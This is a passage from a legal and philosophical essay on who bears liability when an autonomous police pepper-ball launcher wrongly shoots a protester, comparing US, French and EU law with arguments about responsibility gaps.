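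An autonomous launcher, however, fires only under a rule that someone set beforehand. In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a single decision by an official with final authority over the matter can count as city policy. If state and local law give the chief that authority, the chief makes city policy by signing the threshold form.

The city's lawyers would argue that the policy was only to fire at people throwing things, and that hitting Ana was a mistake in carrying it out. That distinction makes sense for an officer who misapplies an order, but it fits software badly. The threshold determines both how many throwers the launcher catches and how many people it hits by mistake, so the chief chose both when he signed. With 5,000 people in the square, the report implied about five wrong shots an hour.

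Ana would still have to prove that the city was at fault. When a policy is lawful on its face, *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown* (1997) requires her to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to the policy's known or obvious consequences. A signed test report is unusually good evidence of that indifference. A court might still accept some rate of error, because every weapon that police carry sometimes hits the wrong person. One error in fifty rallies might be defensible, but five an hour seems indefensible.

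If Ana gets that far, the city cannot defend itself by arguing that the weapon is new, because the Supreme Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980) that cities have no qualified immunity.

This route works because somebody at the police department looked at the settings. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) describe how digital systems have moved discretion in public agencies from the officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. If the city had kept the maker's default setting and never asked what it meant, its lawyers could say that the city had made no decision. Ana would have to argue that installing a weapon without checking its settings was itself deliberate indifference, which is plausible but harder to prove. The law would then favour a city that knew less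 about its own weapon, which is the opposite of what the duty of precaution requires.

In California, she could also sue the city under state law, which generally makes cities liable for their employees' negligence. Federal qualified immunity does not apply to such claims. In other states, the outcome may depend on which force ran the launcher. Section 1983 does not allow damages claims against a state itself, so someone injured by a state police launcher could face more obstacles than someone injured by a city's.

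### Suing federal agents

If federal agents had put up the launcher outside an immigration building like the one in Portland, an injured protester could not sue them under Section 1983, which does not cover people acting under federal authority. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages directly under the Fourth Amendment. The Court has not extended that right to any new kind of case since 1980.

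*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) left little room for damages suits against federal agents for constitutional violations. Robert Boule, who ran an inn beside the Canadian border, said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and later retaliated against him for complaining. The Supreme Court refused to allow his damages claim, reasoning that courts should not create one if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide the matter. A claim over crowd control outside a federal building, with a new kind of weapon, would almost certainly fail that test, so Ana could not recover damages from the agent who switched on the launcher, however reckless the agent had been.

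She could sue the United States instead, under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for many wrongs by its employees. Human Rights Watch lists three exceptions that would block most claims over autonomous weapons in war. Two, for combat and for events in foreign countries, are irrelevant to a rally in Portland. The third protects decisions that involve policy discretion, which could include the choice of weapon and perhaps its threshold. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a case about an FBI team that raided the wrong house in Atlanta, the Supreme Court left lower courts to decide the scope of this exception.

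Ana wins against a city by showing that the firing rule was a policy, but the same evidence could, perversely, defeat her claim against the federal government, because the exception protects policy choices. Her lawyers would have to focus instead on something that was not a policy choice, such as an agent who ignored the manual or skipped a mandatory test.

### Suing the manufacturer

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause, and bystanders can usually claim as well as buyers. Human Rights Watch was pessimistic about using it against the makers of autonomous weapons, but only some of its reasons also apply to protests.

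American courts shield a government contractor from liability if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide a known danger. The protection is strongest for equipment that an army helped to design. It does not normally cover off-the-shelf products, which are what most police departments buy. The Supreme Court based the protection on the federal government's interests in its own contracts.

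A defect is also easier to prove at a rally than on a battlefield. Human Rights Watch points out that a civilian's death in war does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, because the law of war allows some civilian deaths. At a rally, a launcher meant to pick out people throwing things has failed at its task if it shoots someone holding a phone.

The company would answer that the launcher worked as designed, that no detector is perfect, that the manual gave the error rates, and that the city chose to lower the threshold. Matthias made the same argument about candles, and Sparrow made it about programmers who disclose a weakness. The argument is reasonable between the company and the city, but Ana never saw the manual or agreed to any of this.

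Ana would probably have to argue that the design was defective, meaning that a reasonable alternative would have made it safer. Courts judge a design either by the safety an ordinary consumer expects or by weighing its risks against its benefits, and they tend to avoid the first test for complicated technology. She could propose a launcher that sends the image to an operator before it fires, or one whose threshold the buyer cannot lower below a safe level. A computer-aimed launcher with a human trigger already exists, so she would have the comparison that Human Rights Watch expected victims in war to lack. Cost would remain a serious obstacle, because she would need engineers to examine the software and testify about it, and the company would have better engineers.

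Human Rights Watch objects to making manufacturers pay because police who expect the company to bear the cost of mistakes may use the machine more freely. The answer is to let the injured protester sue both the city and the company, which can then argue about their shares.

### The same injury in France

If the square were in Lyon, Ana would claim against the French state in an administrative court and would not need to find an individual defendant. In 1949 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that the state must compensate bystanders whom police injure with exceptionally dangerous weapons, even if the police were not at fault. French courts have since applied this rule to launchers that fire rubber balls, and Ana would ask them to treat pepper balls the same way.

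People against whom the police were acting must prove fault, so the state could argue that Ana was not a bystander because the launcher had selected her. That defence would be awkward, because selecting her was the error, and a court that accepted it would find it hard not to conclude that the police were at fault.

If the French courts failed her, she could go to the European Court of Human Rights. The Convention binds the state, whether an officer or a machine chose the target. France would have to justify the force and carry out an investigation capable of identifying those responsible. In *Ataykaya*, the case of the officer in a balaclava, the Court held Turkey responsible for making such an investigation impossible. France would risk the same finding if a ministry could not say who had lowered a threshold, or refused to open the software to investigators because it belonged to a supplier.

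The Court does not always require a criminal trial when nobody meant any harm, but it did in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The judges held that where officials know of a danger to life and do nothing, compensation is not enough and the criminal courts must deal with the risk they created. A pepper ball seldom threatens life, so Ana's case would be at the edge of that ruling, though it would fit better if the launcher had killed her.

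French criminal law could apply to some of the people involved. The French offence of involuntary injury covers carelessness, whereas the federal crime that American prosecutors use against officers who violate people's rights requires wilful conduct. But people who only created the conditions for an injury are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they could not have been unaware of. The captain and the chief had both read that the lower threshold would multiply the wrong shots by ten, which might be enough to convict them. The sergeant, who followed instructions with an approved weapon, should be safe from conviction. Prosecutors cannot charge the French state, but they can charge the company that made the launcher, and ordinary carelessness is enough to convict a company.

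Ana could also use the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so a launcher bought earlier falls under the old rules of 1985. Both versions make manufacturers pay for defects without proof of negligence. The new one states that software is a product and changes several points that matter in her case:

- **Learning.** A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to go on learning after sale. A company could not treat the launcher's later behaviour as somebody else's problem, as the makers in Matthias's examples do.
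- **Updates.** The company remains liable for defects that come from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- **Evidence.** If Ana presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company may rebut this.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ana needs to show only that a defect was likely. The court must then presume it, again subject to rebuttal.
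- **Shared fault.** The company cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that the police also contributed to the injury. It can try to recover part of the money from them afterwards.

The presumptions largely remove the obstacle that Human Rights Watch thought would defeat victims, the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside complex software. They do not settle what counts as a defect. The test is the safety the public is entitled to expect, and nobody has ruled on what that means for a machine built to shoot at members of the public. The company would argue that people cannot expect perfection, while Ana's lawyers would argue that they can at least expect the machine to distinguish a phone from a bottle.

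The directive covers companies that supply products, not the police who use them. The European Commission had also proposed a law to ease negligence claims over artificial intelligence, including claims against users, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Control over the risk

Ana's case suggests that the responsibility gap is narrower than its defenders claimed, and several philosophers have reached a similar view by other routes. Some accept that responsibility requires control, but say the critics should have looked for control over the risk rather than over the outcome. The sergeant did not control whether the launcher hit Ana, but did control whether anybody in the square faced the risk of a wrong shot, since nobody would have faced it if the launcher had stayed off. On this view the sergeant is responsible for imposing that risk, even though chance and software determined who suffered from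 it. Much of negligence law works this way. For example, a driver who speeds past a school can be negligent without knowing which child will step into the road.

Sparrow concedes part of this. He compares a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can fully predict it to long-range artillery, where the officer who fires remains responsible for shells that go astray. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine has goals and reasons of its own, so that its choices no longer belong to the people who sent it. He calls that boundary fuzzy, and newer systems may be closer to it than those of 2007, but a launcher that scores arm movements against a fixed threshold is still far from it.

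Matthias's version also depends on machines that learn while in use, as his main examples do, and police can refuse to buy such machines. France required the software in its camera trial to stop learning once installed, and a city could demand the same of a launcher. Another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, is closer to Ana's case. Its designers deliberately made it prone to false alarms because missing a cancer was worse. Matthias thinks it unfair to blame the programmer for those errors if everybody knew of them beforehand. But someone chose which error to prefer, and for a launcher it is safer to accept more misses, because false alarms injure people. The captain chose to accept more false alarms.

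Errors by these machines are also easier to foresee than the argument implies. Human Rights Watch cites a test in which an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. After it was given more data, the model made the same mistake with higher confidence. Human Rights Watch uses the example to argue for a ban, but the test also shows that researchers can find such errors before deployment. A police force that skips such tests cannot easily claim that the result was unforeseeable.

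Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility gaps are real but existed before learning machines. Large organisations have long caused harm for which no single person was to blame, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps: there may be nobody to blame, which they call a gap in culpability; people may be unable to explain their own actions to one another; public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens; and the people who build and use a system may not realise that preventing harm is their job. They criticise writers who treat the problem as hopeless, writers who dismiss it, and lawyers who expect new liability rules to solve all of it. They propose designing the whole organisation, not just the machine, to stay under meaningful human control.

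Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller set out a more relaxed position in 2016. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the engineers took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk as low as they could. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could meet a similar standard. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet agreed what reasonable care means for such systems. The launcher also differs from a bridge because people cross a bridge for their own benefit and its builders do not intend it to hurt anybody, whereas the launcher exposed Ana to risk without benefiting her.

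Defenders of the machines can point out that an officer who mistook Ana's phone for a bottle could also have claimed qualified immunity, and might have had a better claim because he would have had to decide in a moment. Officers rarely pay even when they lose. *Police Indemnification* (2014), by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, found that officers personally paid about 0.02 per cent of the money in the civil rights settlements and judgments it studied against American police forces, and governments paid almost all of the rest. If Ana wants compensation, it makes little difference that a machine fired rather than an officer.

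There is also a moral case for using the machine. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the humans who decide on force must remain responsible for it, but that a commander who refuses an AI system that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may also have dirty hands. Similarly, a police chief who sent nervous officers with hand-held launchers, knowing that a tested machine would blind fewer people, would bear some responsibility. So far no police force has produced tests showing that a machine would blind fewer people.

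### The operator as crumple zone

A law that requires somebody to be blamed may put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving complex automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. In the accidents she describes, according to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

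An American case shows how criminal liability can fall on a machine's operator rather than the company. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, because Vasquez had a duty to watch the road. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while the car did nearly all the driving.

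In Ana's case the sergeant is the most exposed. Reporters will find the sergeant's name first, and an internal inquiry can suspend a sergeant much more easily than it can question a chief's signature or a supplier's training data. Qualified immunity protects the sergeant from damages, but not from dismissal or public anger.

Adding a human to the process can make it harder to assign blame fairly. Suppose a city responds to a scandal by requiring an operator to approve every shot, at forty targets a minute. The operator will be the obvious person to blame for the next wrong shot, despite having had little time to check the target. Sparrow raised a similar problem about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe, asking whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the label is wrong. Meaningful human control should therefore be a condition for blaming an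 operator as well as for using the weapon.

### Compensation, punishment and explanation

None of the four claims has to prevent Ana from getting compensation. Negligence and product liability do not require intent, and knowing the error rate in advance is enough foresight. Under the new EU presumptions, a court can award damages without a full explanation of the software. In America, her obstacles are mostly qualified immunity, *Egbert* and the policy exception, which a person shot by an officer would also face.

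A legislature could make the government that uses the weapon pay on proof of injury alone, as some countries do for people harmed by vaccines. Human Rights Watch considered such a scheme and objected that paying a victim assigns no blame, deters little and does not recognise that somebody has wronged her. Those are good reasons to do more than compensate victims, but not to withhold compensation. The French rule on dangerous police weapons already goes a long way towards such a scheme.

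The absence of intention matters a great deal for punishment. Nobody here deserves a conviction for deliberately blinding Ana, and the same would be true of an officer who honestly mistook her phone for a bottle. With a machine, prosecutors would look for guilt in the approval of the threshold and the neglect of warnings, because those were the serious choices. Unlike the East German leaders, a chief who accepts a known error rate does not intend any deaths, and in the United States he would probably face no criminal charge. Offences that cover recklessness in deploying a weapon could narrow this gap. It matters less that nobody can punish the launcher itself, since courts never needed to punish spring guns.

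Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Sparrow objected that it is unfair to punish officers for what they could not control, but this objection is much weaker if they volunteered. The idea suits resignation and loss of rank better than prison, since courts do not normally convict people just because they agreed to take the blame. A police chief who had to accept responsibility this way might also read the machine's test report more carefully.

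Machines and officers differ most in how well investigators can explain their decisions. A log can hold the video, the score, the threshold and the software version, and, unlike an officer's memory, it does not change over time. Investigators could run the same video through the same version again, replace the phone with an empty hand, or change the colour of Ana's skin or sleeve, and see when the launcher fires. They cannot repeat an officer's decision in this way. The method fails if the software kept learning and nobody saved the version that fired, or if the supplier refuses access.

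But those tests show only which inputs raise the score, which doesn't give a reason for harming Ana. Matthias observed that people can test how a neural network responds to examples without being able to read what it has stored. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, argues that people must stay involved closely enough to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the particular case. Outside combat, Brehm would require a human to be personally engaged in every use of force. An officer might lie in the report that the Human Rights Committee expects after an injury, but a court can cross-examine him on what he saw and why he thought it dangerous. The chief could explain why the threshold was 90, and an engineer could show that a raised arm pushed the score to 93, but neither could say why anyone thought it necessary to shoot Ana, because no one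 had considered her case.
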